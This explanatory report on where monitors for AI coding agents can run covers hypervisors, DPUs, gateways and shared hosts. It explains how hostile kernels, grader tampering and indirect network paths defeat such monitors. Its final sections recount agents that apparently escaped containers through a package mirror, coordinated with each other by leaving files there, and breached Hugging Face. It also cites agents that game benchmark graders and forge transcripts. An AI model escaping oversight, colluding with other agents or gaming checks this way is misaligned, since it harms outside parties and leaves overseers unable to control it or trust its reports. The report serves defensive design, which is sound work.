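To list the guest's processes, for example, the monitor needs the layout that this version of the kernel uses to store them. Suppose the kernel keeps a record for each process, with its number at byte 40, its name at byte 60 and the address of the next record at byte 100. The monitor finds the first record at address 1,000, reads the number at 1,040 and the name at 1,060, and finds the address 5,000 at 1,100. It reads the next record at 5,000 and continues until an address leads back to the first record. These are virtual addresses in the guest, so the monitor also has to translate each one through the guest's page tables. If a kernel update moved the name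 to byte 64, the monitor would read the wrong bytes as the name.

Livewire took this knowledge from a tool that programmers used to analyse Linux crashes. One of its checks, the lie detector, compared the processes found in memory with those that the guest's own programs reported. If an attacker had replaced the program that lists processes, the two lists would differ. The hypervisor could also block some actions, such as changes to protected parts of the kernel's memory. If the monitor crashed, the hypervisor could suspend the guest until the monitor restarted, so the system could fail closed without the guest's cooperation.

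Reading a guest's memory from the hypervisor works well as long as the guest's kernel is uncompromised. An adversary who controls the kernel cannot stop the hypervisor from reading memory, but can change what the bytes mean. For example, the kernel can run a process that it has left out of its process list, or keep false records for the monitor to read. Sina Bahram and colleagues demonstrated this in 2010 with DKSM, an attack that altered a guest kernel's data structures so that introspection tools read the memory correctly but misinterpreted it and reported a false state.

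Later research made more progress on reducing the engineering work than on handling a hostile kernel. Virtuoso (Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, 2011) records what an ordinary inspection program does inside a trusted guest and generates a tool that does the same from outside, so nobody has to work out the kernel's layout by hand. The tool still assumes that the watched kernel uses the expected layout.

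Lycosid (Jones and colleagues, 2008) relied on evidence that is harder to fake. The processor has to load a process's page tables to run it, and the hypervisor can observe this. If the guest uses more sets of page tables than the number of processes it reports, a process is probably hidden. However, this doesn't reveal what the hidden process is doing, and an adversary can avoid the extra set by running code inside an existing process. In a 2014 review, Bhushan Jain and colleagues considered the problem largely solved for honest kernels but still open for malicious ones.

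For the coding assistant, introspection could therefore do more than the exported logs. It might find the test process and the key in memory before the test encrypts the key for upload, and the hypervisor could then pause the guest. If the agent has taken over the guest's kernel, the monitor should treat what it reconstructs from memory only as a clue and rely on what the hypervisor handles itself, such as disk operations and network packets. In a confidential VM, this introspection does not work because the hardware hides the guest's memory from the host.

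### On a DPU

A DPU runs separately from the host, so a monitor on it can survive the loss of the host's kernel. NVIDIA offers several such products for its BlueField DPUs, and most public information about them comes from NVIDIA.

DOCA Argus monitors a host for attacks. According to NVIDIA, it runs on the DPU and reads small pieces of the host's memory directly, with no software on the host. It identifies the host's version of Linux and uses a map of that version's memory to reconstruct the running processes and threads. It then compares programs with the ones the operator expects, partly by their hashes, and sends alerts to the operator's security systems.

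NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) gives examples of the events, including new processes, with their names and process IDs, and connections that give an outsider a command line on the host, with the addresses and the amount of data transferred. In this arrangement, the operator manages the DPU over a separate network, and the host can use it as an ordinary network card but cannot access its controls.

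NVIDIA claims that Argus can still detect threats if the operating system is compromised. Because Argus runs separately from the host, an adversary who controls the host's kernel may be unable to stop it. But Argus reconstructs processes from memory much as Livewire did, and a hostile kernel writes the records that it reads. DKSM showed that a kernel can falsify such records, so NVIDIA overstates the case when it calls host memory the "authoritative source of truth" about a system's activity. An independent test would need to check whether a hostile kernel can make the memory maps inaccurate, and whether it can use the IOMMU, which the host's kernel normally configures, to block the DPU from reading some areas of memory.

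Argus only observes, but other software on the DPU can block file requests and network traffic. DOCA Vault checks each request to open, read or write a file in networked storage before allowing it, and DOCA Flow can make the DPU act as a firewall. Vault relies on Argus to identify the process making each request, so if a hostile kernel can make one process look like another to Argus, Vault may approve a request it should deny. A firewall rule based only on addresses does not have this weakness, because packets pass through the DPU whatever the kernel's records contain.

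BlueField Astra extends this network control to the fast network cards that connect GPUs in different machines. NVIDIA says host software used to configure these cards, but in the new Vera Rubin NVL72 systems the DPU configures them and controls all network traffic into and out of the machine. Customers can send data through the cards but cannot change their rules. For a service split over several machines, the rules could therefore also cover the direct memory transfers that bypass ordinary proxies. Astra mainly keeps customers apart and enforces network rules, while Argus supplies the monitoring.

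NVIDIA announced Sentry, its watchdog for agents, in September 2026. The DPU sits on the machine's only path to the model, so Sentry can follow the agent's activity from outside the host and cut the agent off (NVIDIA, 2026). *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. It also reports that Sentry is part of a reference design that requires supported hardware. An agent without a path to its model can't choose new steps, but programs it has already started may keep running, so a quarantine also has to stop those programs or cut their connections.

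NVIDIA promises quarantine within milliseconds. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much data is being stolen. NVIDIA says its DPU software enforces policies at up to 800 gigabits a second, and a link that fast carries 100 MB in a millisecond. The main model's 28 GB of weights would take at least 280 milliseconds to send, so a quick quarantine could stop most of the theft. A deployment key fits in a single packet and would get out before the quarantine began. To protect small secrets, the DPU needs a rule that blocks the connection in advance.

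HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry can also inspect an agent's reasoning, but notes that NVIDIA has given few details. The connection to the model is normally encrypted, so it seems Sentry must either have the keys or serve as an endpoint of the encrypted connection. It also seems limited to the reasoning that the model's provider sends, which may be only a summary.

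Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA told Reuters its platform could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That is plausible, since those agents had to get network traffic out of a restricted environment, but NVIDIA has not published a reconstruction of the incident to support the claim. Independent tests of Argus, Astra and Sentry are also hard to find. A buyer can reasonably rely on the separation between host and DPU, which has a clear mechanism, but has reason to treat the detection claims as unproven until such tests appear.

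### A gateway on another server

The last position is a gateway on its own server, between the agent and the model. All prompts, answers and tool results pass through it in plain text, and it can block any of them. This is the router with a classifier from the earlier section on split services, not OpenShell's gateway, which distributes policies.

This gives the gateway the clearest view of why something is happening. In the example, it receives the planted text when the sandbox returns the file's contents, then receives the malicious test's code and the command to run it. It can hold back the command before the sandbox runs it, but it cannot directly see what the test does. If the test runs a program from a downloaded package, that program's code may never appear in the conversation. The gateway also relies on the sandbox to report the result, so an adversary who controls the sandbox can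 falsely report that all tests passed.

The best time to catch a planted instruction is before it reaches the model. Anthropic warns that once a tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Claude Code and Cowork therefore send tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them. Anthropic accepts the added delay and notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection.

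A distant gateway can also lack information that exists only near the agent. Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. To reject requests that planted instructions had caused to be made with a stranger's access key, Anthropic therefore put the check inside Cowork's virtual machine, where the software can identify which key belongs to the session. However, an adversary who takes over the virtual machine's kernel may be able to disable the check.

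A gateway on a separate server keeps working if the agent's host is lost. Its weak points are its own server and any route that bypasses it, such as a direct connection from the sandbox to the inference server.

### What distance costs

An adversary has to break more to disable a monitor that is farther from the agent, but the evidence that monitor gets is usually harder to interpret. When the planted test runs, an endpoint sensor can record that the test runner opened the deployment key. The hypervisor sees a read of certain blocks on a virtual disk and would have to work out which file they belong to. A firewall on the DPU sees a few kilobytes of encrypted data going to an address.

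This rule applies only partly to the gateway, because the gateway receives the conversation itself. The conversation shows what the model asked for, but the gateway has only the sandbox's report of what happened.

The practical answer is to use two monitors that depend on different machines and compare their records, as Livewire's lie detector did with its two lists of processes. If the supervisor's log contains no connections for a given minute but the DPU counted 3 GB leaving, something is wrong with the supervisor or the traffic rules. An operator can notice this without understanding the agent's reasoning. The comparison fails when the adversary uses a permitted connection, because both records then agree.

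For the coding assistant, a sensible pair of monitors would be a supervisor that does not share the sandbox's kernel and a gateway with a classifier on another server. A company that runs its own model could add a probe with little overhead, while one that buys access to a model must rely on the provider's probes. A DPU makes most sense where the servers already have one, and the company could start with its network rules. The table compares the seven positions.

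| Where the monitor runs | What data arrives | Block or observe | Whose compromise removes or misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the inference server | activations, prompts, answers | can stop the answer | the inference server or its kernel |
| A process on the agent's operating system | program starts, file access, connections | observes; blocks if the kernel lets it refuse actions | that system's kernel or an administrator |
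| A neighbouring container | traffic sent through it, shared folders | blocks that traffic | the shared kernel, or whoever manages the containers |
| A supervisor such as OpenShell's | program, destination and port; type and path of decrypted requests | blocks | any kernel it shares with the agent, or the gateway that sets its policy |
| The hypervisor | raw guest memory, disk and network operations | can block or pause the guest | the hypervisor or host; a hostile guest kernel can mislead it |
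| A DPU | packets, storage requests, pieces of host memory | Argus observes; Vault, Flow and Astra's network rules block | the DPU or its management network; a hostile host kernel may mislead Argus |
| A gateway on another server | prompts, answers, proposed tool calls, reported results | blocks | the gateway's server, or a route around it; a hostile sandbox can report false results |

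## How a monitor fails when it shares a host with the system it watches

Many companies will run a coding assistant's monitor on the same host as the assistant's sandbox, because they have only one machine or because the product they bought works that way. Sharing a host can make the monitor fail in five ways. The assistant may be able to change the monitor's code or settings, feed it false evidence, or use up the processor time, memory or disk space it needs. Anyone with an administrator account that covers both the sandbox and the monitor can switch the monitor off. A single fault may also stop everything on the host at once.

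A designer has to check for each of these failures separately, because fixing one often doesn't prevent the others. For example, a supervisor that runs from a read-only image can still run out of memory.

### Code and settings that the agent can change

A monitor has a program file, a running copy of that program in memory, and settings such as the list of addresses the agent may contact. An adversary who can change any of these can turn the monitor off. The adversary may only need to add one address to the list, which is less conspicuous than turning the monitor off.

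The usual countermeasure is to give the monitor its own account, make its files read-only for everyone else, and have it load only settings that the operator has digitally signed. Settings are easy to overlook. For example, if the monitor also reads rules from a file in the project folder so that developers can adjust them for each project, the agent can change those rules, because its work includes editing files in that folder.

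These protections all depend on the kernel. Even when the monitor checks a file's signature, the kernel reads the file for it, so an adversary who controls the kernel can get around the protections. Putting the monitor in a separate virtual machine solves this problem, and Windows has a variant that works inside a single operating system.

### How Windows shields security code from its own kernel

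Microsoft's *Virtualization-based Security (VBS)* describes an isolated environment for security code, designed on the assumption that an attacker can take over the Windows kernel. The environment relies on a second set of page tables that only the hypervisor controls, as with Firecracker.

Windows runs on top of its own hypervisor and divides itself into two virtual trust levels. The ordinary kernel and all ordinary programs run at level 0, while a small secure kernel and the protected code run at level 1. The hypervisor keeps separate memory access rights for each level. If a password is stored on a memory page that belongs to level 1, code at level 1 can read it, but if the ordinary kernel tries, the processor blocks the read and passes control to the hypervisor. The ordinary kernel can't get around this by rewriting its own page tables, because the block comes from the hypervisor's tables.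 Microsoft says that a secret stored this way stays safe even if an adversary compromises level 0.

A feature called memory integrity uses the same mechanism to protect the ordinary kernel's code. A checker at level 1 verifies each piece of kernel code before it can run. The hypervisor then lets level 0 execute that code but not change it. An adversary who finds a flaw in a driver therefore can't simply add new instructions to the kernel. They may still be able to change the kernel's data, including the process records that DKSM falsified.

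The protected code now depends on the hypervisor, which Microsoft's *Virtual Secure Mode* describes as the only component that controls access to the isolated memory. The ordinary kernel still schedules the protected code, so it can delay that code. Someone also has to write the monitor's protected part for level 1, because turning on Virtual Secure Mode doesn't move an ordinary monitor there.

Users can also turn memory integrity off. Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026) reports that Microsoft published instructions in 2022 for disabling it to make games run faster. The article also describes Windows Baseline Protection, a preview feature that checks eight protections together, including memory integrity, and produces a hardware-backed token that a server can verify. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027. A company's supervisor could then check the token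 and withhold passwords from a computer whose protections are off.

### Evidence that the agent controls

A monitor whose code nobody can change still fails if the monitored system supplies its evidence. Microsoft warns developers about the same problem with enclaves, which are protected regions inside an ordinary program. The surrounding program cannot read or alter the enclave, but any data it sends the enclave may be false.

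The countermeasure is to collect evidence at points the monitored system doesn't control. For the coding assistant, the supervisor's proxy is a better source for the list of network connections than a log written in the sandbox. A copy of the model's output from the inference server is better than the agent's transcript, which Li and colleagues found an agent could forge. But some evidence, such as whether the agent's code passes its tests, exists only inside the sandbox.

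An automated grader is a monitor that decides whether an agent has completed a task, and companies use its scores to choose models. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) explains why a grader can't trust tests that run in an environment the agent has modified. The grader usually has to run the agent's code to test it. While running, that code may be able to alter the tests, the tools they use or the report of the result, so a reported pass doesn't prove that the agent completed the task.

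As a practical example of this failure, Houlamy and colleagues cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Moving the tests to a clean environment helps only partly, because the agent's code still runs there. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which they also cite, the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts when the tests ran in a separate, clean container.

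### Separating the test from the verdict

SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, applies privilege separation, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. It grades a task in five steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which then shuts down.
2. SplitBench collects the files the agent changed in the folders meant for its work and puts them into a fresh copy of the original environment. Changes elsewhere stay behind.
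3. A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs outside that environment, sends in the inputs for one test case. A small adapter runs the agent's code on them and returns the outputs.
4. SplitBench checks the size and format of the outputs and destroys the environment, so one case cannot affect the next.
5. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides whether the code passes.

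In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The test environment receives the expression but not the expected answer. Code that only reports success doesn't pass, because the Oracle checks for the value "ace". SplitBench treats everything in the test environment as hostile, including its own adapter. Only the expected answers, any unpublished test inputs and a random seed have to stay secret.

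For SplitBench, AI agents tried to convert all 202 tasks from two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. They converted 180, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7 per cent of 1,374 comparisons on the same work. Five of the 18 disagreements arose because the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the original grader ran test files that the agent being tested had changed or added, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own files.

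During conversion, the researchers also tried 429 ways of tampering with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench none. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a conversion had to reject all the attacks written for it before the researchers would include it. A second experiment is better evidence. An AI attacker tried to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once knowing only SplitBench's design and once with the grading code as well. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

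| | Attacker knows the design | Attacker also has the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed because the original tests were too loose | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |

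Privilege separation therefore addressed tampering but not weak tests. In at least 34 of the 180 tasks, work that doesn't solve the task can pass the benchmark's own tests. The Oracle also checks only what the code returns, with no evidence of how the code produced it, so three faked implementations passed.

The experiment did not test the isolation itself, because the researchers told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the surrounding machine. The design assumes that the containers are secure, but SplitBench runs on Docker, so a kernel flaw could expose the Oracle and its answers. Houlamy and colleagues note that microVMs could replace the containers without changing the design. They also made an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the Oracle accepts the regression test results that the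 untrusted environment reports.

A company faces the same problem whenever it merges an agent's code because "all tests passed" in the sandbox. Rerunning the developers' copy of the tests in a fresh environment would catch altered test files but not code that falsifies the result while the tests run. To catch that, the company would have to keep the expected answers and judge the results outside the environment where the code runs, which may be worth the work only for its most sensitive code.

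An easier safeguard to add is a canary, a random value hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canaries for benchmarks. If one appears in an agent's answer, the agent has accessed something it should not have, and its score is invalid. This check misses an agent that reads the hidden data without repeating the canary.

### Using up what the monitor needs

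A monitor on a shared host competes with the agent for processor time. Suppose the host has eight processor cores and the agent's test suite starts 200 busy threads. Without control groups, Linux shares the cores roughly evenly among all busy threads, so a supervisor with one thread gets 8/201, or about 4 per cent, of a core. A check that needs 50 milliseconds of processor time then takes about 1.25 seconds. If the supervisor fails open after one second, an ordinary test run disables it. If the operator puts the supervisor and the sandbox into separate control groups with equal shares, the supervisor gets a whole core when it needs one, and the check takes 50 milliseconds again.

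Memory and disk need similar limits. When Linux runs out of memory, it kills a process to free some, and it is likely to choose a monitor that holds a lot of data in memory. The operator can cap the sandbox's memory and exempt the monitor from being killed. Putting the monitor's records on a separate disk partition keeps the sandbox from filling the space they need.

Moving the monitor out of the sandbox doesn't remove this risk if code in the sandbox can still control how much work the monitor does. In one conversion, Houlamy and colleagues found that the Oracle reserved memory based on a number reported by the agent's code, so a very large number could have exhausted the memory of the Oracle's host. They gave every Oracle a memory limit, and a case now fails if its Oracle exceeds that limit.

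Limits guarantee the monitor a fixed capacity, but the agent may generate more activity than the monitor can check. If the supervisor can check 200 file accesses a second and the test suite makes 10,000 in five seconds, 9,000 are still waiting when the suite finishes and take another 45 seconds to clear. The operator can either slow the sandbox down to the supervisor's pace or let those accesses go ahead unchecked. Control groups also don't divide a processor's cache or its connection to memory, so competition from other programs can slow a monitor even when it has a core to itself.

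### One administrator for both

An administrator can normally stop any program on a host, change its settings and delete its files. An agent that has administrator rights, or can obtain them, can therefore turn off a monitor on the same host. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive that the industry is already hearing of ransomware tools that disable endpoint sensors.

The agent should therefore run without administrator rights, and different people should administer the agent and the monitor. A company can also require two people to approve any change that weakens the monitor. To check this separation, the company can list every account that can stop the monitor, change its rules or delete the machine it runs on, and compare that list with the accounts the agent or its operators can use. The list is often longer than people expect, since it includes the software update tool's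 account, the hypervisor's management account and the cloud account billed for the server.

Even when the monitor has its own administrator, someone usually still has authority over both administrators. Whoever runs the company's directory of accounts can reset the monitoring administrator's password, even if the monitor is on a different server. Separate administrators also slow repairs, because the person on duty when the supervisor crashes at night may not have permission to restart it.

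### One fault that stops both

If the host loses power, both the supervisor and the agent stop. That is usually safe, except for anything the agent has already started on other machines. The dangerous case is a fault that disables two safety layers while the agent keeps running. Suppose the company relies on the supervisor to block uploads and on an endpoint sensor to catch any the supervisor misses. If both get their information from the same kernel feature, a fault in that feature can leave both unable to detect uploads.

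Engineers in functional safety, the field concerned with equipment that must fail safely, estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Each layer fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures has a common cause that disables both layers. The probability that one layer fails on its own is (1 − β)p, so both fail separately with probability (1 − β)²p². Both fail together from a common cause with probability βp. Adding the two gives:

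P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)²p² + βp

With p = 0.01, the results are:

| β | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, two layers fail together about eleven times as often as if they were independent. A third layer with the same common weakness hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from βp, the probability of a common-cause failure. As with duplicate classifiers, the company would gain more by reducing β, the share of failures with a common cause, for instance by running the two layers on different operating systems.

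The model assumes that failures happen at random, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose that in ordinary operation one input in a thousand triggers a flaw in a kernel that both layers use. An adversary who has the same software can search for such an input on their own computer, where nobody is watching, and then use it on the first attempt. During the attack, both layers fail with a probability close to 1, whatever β was in the accident records. The model is therefore useful for estimating outages, but to assess attacks a designer needs a list of what the two layers share and an estimate of how hard each item is to break.

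### Freedom from interference

Car makers routinely run safety functions on the same processor as less critical software, and their standards describe what separation this requires. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of failures that spread from one component to another and could violate a safety requirement. It considers three routes:

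- **Memory.** One component must not corrupt another's code or data. Hardware memory protection usually enforces this.
- **Time.** A component must not keep another from running when it needs to. Designers give each one fixed time slots and add a watchdog, a timer that reacts if a component doesn't report in time.
- **Communication.** A component must notice if a message arrives late, twice, out of order or damaged. Sequence numbers, checksums and deadlines reveal such errors.

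IEC 61508 similarly calls for independence "in space", which covers memory, and in time. If safety software shares a computer with other software, all of it has to meet the safety requirements unless the designer shows that the parts are sufficiently independent or that any violation of independence is under control. For the coding assistant, this means the company would have to treat the sandbox as part of the supervisor until it could show that the sandbox can't disturb the supervisor. Anderson reached much the same conclusion about programs that escape a reference monitor's checks.

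Two programs can be free from interference and still fail together, for example when their processor overheats. ISO 26262 therefore uses "independence" for a stronger property that also excludes common-cause failures. Designers who need independence may use separate hardware, as some do for the safety controllers in vehicles and robots.

These techniques also mainly protect against accidents. A checksum reveals a message damaged by electrical noise, but an adversary who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. A monitor that may face a hostile agent needs digital signatures or secret keys to detect such changes. The three routes are still a useful checklist for such a monitor, although none of them covers an administrator shared by the monitor and the system it watches.

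### The CrowdStrike outage

A monitor with enough privilege to control its host can also crash it. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's endpoint sensor, Falcon, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). CIO Dive puts Fortune 500 companies' losses at more than $5 billion.

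Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets the sensor see activity across the whole system, block malicious programs and files, and start before most malware can. The company frequently sends the sensor new detection rules, which it classes as data, not code.

One type of rule in CrowdStrike's sensor could refer to 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted anything as the twenty-first value. The company's tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. The update of 19 July contained the first rule that checked the twenty-first value. Looking for that value, the sensor read past the end of its list and caused a memory error. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the error stopped the whole computer,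 whereas in an ordinary program it would have ended only that program. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

A second server gave no protection if it ran the same sensor and received the same update. In the beta-factor model, β, the fraction of failures that share a common cause, was close to 1 even for computers that otherwise had little in common.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. New rules now go to a few computers first and reach larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can also decide when to accept them. About 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

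Microsoft's changes took longer. It agreed with its security partners that they would release all updates to their products gradually, and announced a tool for remotely repairing computers that can't start. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), selected partners were to receive, the following month, a preview of a platform for running security products outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced the platform's general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

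With the new platform, the security product runs as an ordinary program. Windows components watch files, processes, the registry (the database of Windows settings) and the system's record of open resources. They notify the product of relevant events, and it can have Windows block those events. If the product crashes, the kernel should keep running, and Windows has recovery mechanisms for problems during start-up.

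Moving a monitor out of the kernel protects the host from the monitor, but security experts interviewed by CIO Dive before the release expected drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches Windows internals, said that a program outside the kernel learns of a new process only after the process has started, which may be too late. The platform's blocking function seems to address that objection. He also expected slower access to the system. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that malware runs with the same privileges as a monitor outside the kernel and so has a better chance of stopping it.

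The change is also gradual. Sophos and Bitdefender plan their first products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike for early 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will augment its kernel-level protection, so part of Falcon will apparently stay in the kernel. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and that a security product outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule.

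A supervisor that fails closed can cause a small version of the same outage even if it has no special access to the kernel. If the company sends a faulty policy to every supervisor at once, all its agents stop. Sending the policy to one server in twenty and waiting an hour before updating the rest limits the outage to 5 per cent of the agents.

### Reasons to keep a monitor on the host

Despite these risks, some monitoring works best on the agent's host. A sensor there gets more detailed evidence and responds faster than a distant monitor. Suppose a check takes 5 microseconds on the same host and 500 over the network. For a test suite that opens 10,000 files, checking each one adds 0.05 seconds locally and 5 seconds remotely. Developers may tolerate the local delay but switch off the remote check.

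A local monitor needs no extra server, certificates or firewall rules, any of which somebody could misconfigure. It also keeps working when the network fails. With a remote monitor, the company must either stop its agents during every network outage or let them run unwatched.

CrowdStrike (2026) adds that tools which watch only the network miss an agent that runs on the same computer as its model, because the prompts and answers never leave that computer. CrowdStrike sells endpoint sensors and benefits from this argument, but the limitation is real. A network monitor could still detect the agent uploading a file, but not what led to the upload.

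The company also offers a version of Falcon that runs inside the virtual machine of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. This version restores the visibility that corporate security teams lost when the agent moved into a virtual machine. But like any sensor inside a guest, it is only as safe as the guest's kernel.

For the coding assistant, it is reasonable to run detailed, frequent checks on the sandbox's host and keep passwords, policies and the power to end a session on another machine. The remote supervisor can then test the local sensor, for example by having the sandbox open a harmless file at random times and withholding passwords if the sensor doesn't report it within a few seconds. This would catch a sensor that has crashed, run out of memory or lost its source of events. An adversary who controls the sandbox's kernel could still forward the expected reports and suppress the others, so the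 remote supervisor should never release a password only because the local sensor reports no problems.

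## Network exits, shared services and credentials

Keeping passwords and policies on another machine does not help much if the sandbox can indirectly reach that machine or the internet. Services that accept requests from the sandbox usually have connections that it lacks, so the sandbox can be no more isolated than they are.

### Paths out of the sandbox

Suppose the company blocks the coding assistant's sandbox from the internet and sets up a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public software packages. When the test runner asks for a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror downloads it. The firewall correctly reports no connection between the sandbox and the internet, but there is a path in two steps:

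sandbox → package mirror → internet

Engineers can draw the whole service as a graph, with an arrow from each component to every other component it can send requests to. A component's transitive reachability is the set of components it can reach by following any number of arrows.

| From | To | Purpose of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package mirror | install packages |
| Package mirror | Internet | download packages it does not have |
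| Sandbox | Name server | turn a site's name into an address |
| Name server | Internet | look up names it does not know |
| Sandbox | Supervisor | request a connection |
| Supervisor | Internet | forward approved requests |

"No direct internet access" means only that no single arrow leads from the sandbox to the internet. In this graph, the sandbox can still reach the internet by three paths, each through one other node.

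As long as the mirror works as intended, it only sends out package names and brings in packages. But an adversary who takes over the mirror can use all of its connections. A useful measure is therefore how many components, besides the sandbox, an adversary must take over to get an unrestricted connection. In this graph, taking over one such component is enough on every path.

The company can raise that number for the mirror by adding an importer, a separate program that the sandbox cannot contact. Every night, the importer downloads approved packages and copies them to the mirror, and the firewall stops the mirror from opening connections. An adversary on the mirror can then only reply when the importer connects, so they also need a flaw in the importer. But a developer who needs a new package may have to wait until the next day.

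### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the setup that failed.

Each training or evaluation run had its own containers, where the agent could use tools such as a command line and a browser. OpenAI enforced the network boundary separately, so breaking out of a container did not automatically give an agent internet access. Network rules varied, and some workloads could read web pages through a central cache. Containers installed software from an internal mirror that ran JFrog's Artifactory. Many workloads logged in to the mirror with the same credential.

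The mirror also connected the sandboxes to one another. From May, agents left files there for other agents to find, and the shared credential let them do this without exploiting any flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, but the mirror's software does not keep its users' activity separate.

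The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test that probably included some impossible tasks. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

### Three alerts

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

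The second alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the mirror unavailable. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt mirror into service early the next day. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

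This response fixed a flaw, but the rebuilt mirror still accepted requests from the sandboxes and could still reach the internet. Agents exploited a different flaw to get out through it again on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online.

On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the mirror's permissions. This time responders stopped the active evaluations and began to disable the test throughout the research environment. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company took about a week to learn of the breach.

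### The changes, matched to the boundaries that failed

| Boundary | How it failed | Change that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Between a container and the machine under it | agents gained control of the virtual machine around their containers | high-risk model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Between the sandboxes and the internet | the network controls blocked direct connections but allowed requests to the mirror | two independent layers of network isolation, at the sandbox and at the cluster |
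| Around shared services | agents took over the mirror and used its connections | OpenAI removed the mirror and is hardening, restricting or replacing other services |
| Between workloads and the network's settings | agents with stolen credentials opened new entrances from the internet | gateways and firewalls that workloads and compromised services cannot reconfigure |

The stronger sandbox would probably have done the least to prevent the breach of Hugging Face. On 9 July, an agent that already controlled the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the mirror. An agent in a perfectly sealed virtual machine could have got out the same way, as long as it could still send requests to the mirror.

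Virtual machines matter more for the 19 July incident, in which agents broke out of the mirror's own container and took over the machine it ran on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger isolation for code that models write and for software that could be compromised by processing model outputs. A mirror that accepts requests from agents seems to be such software.

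The same post says that OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to get unauthorised internet access. Applied to the coding assistant's graph, this design would require an adversary to take over at least two components besides the sandbox on every path. Two layers of network isolation achieve this only if they don't share an exception. If both let the sandbox reach a mirror that can open connections to the internet, the adversary needs to take over only the mirror.

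### What has happened since August

OpenAI has gone further and now trains its most capable models without live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers and other tools but use them on a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI plans to continue this until better safeguards justify more access, but it does not say what those safeguards would be.

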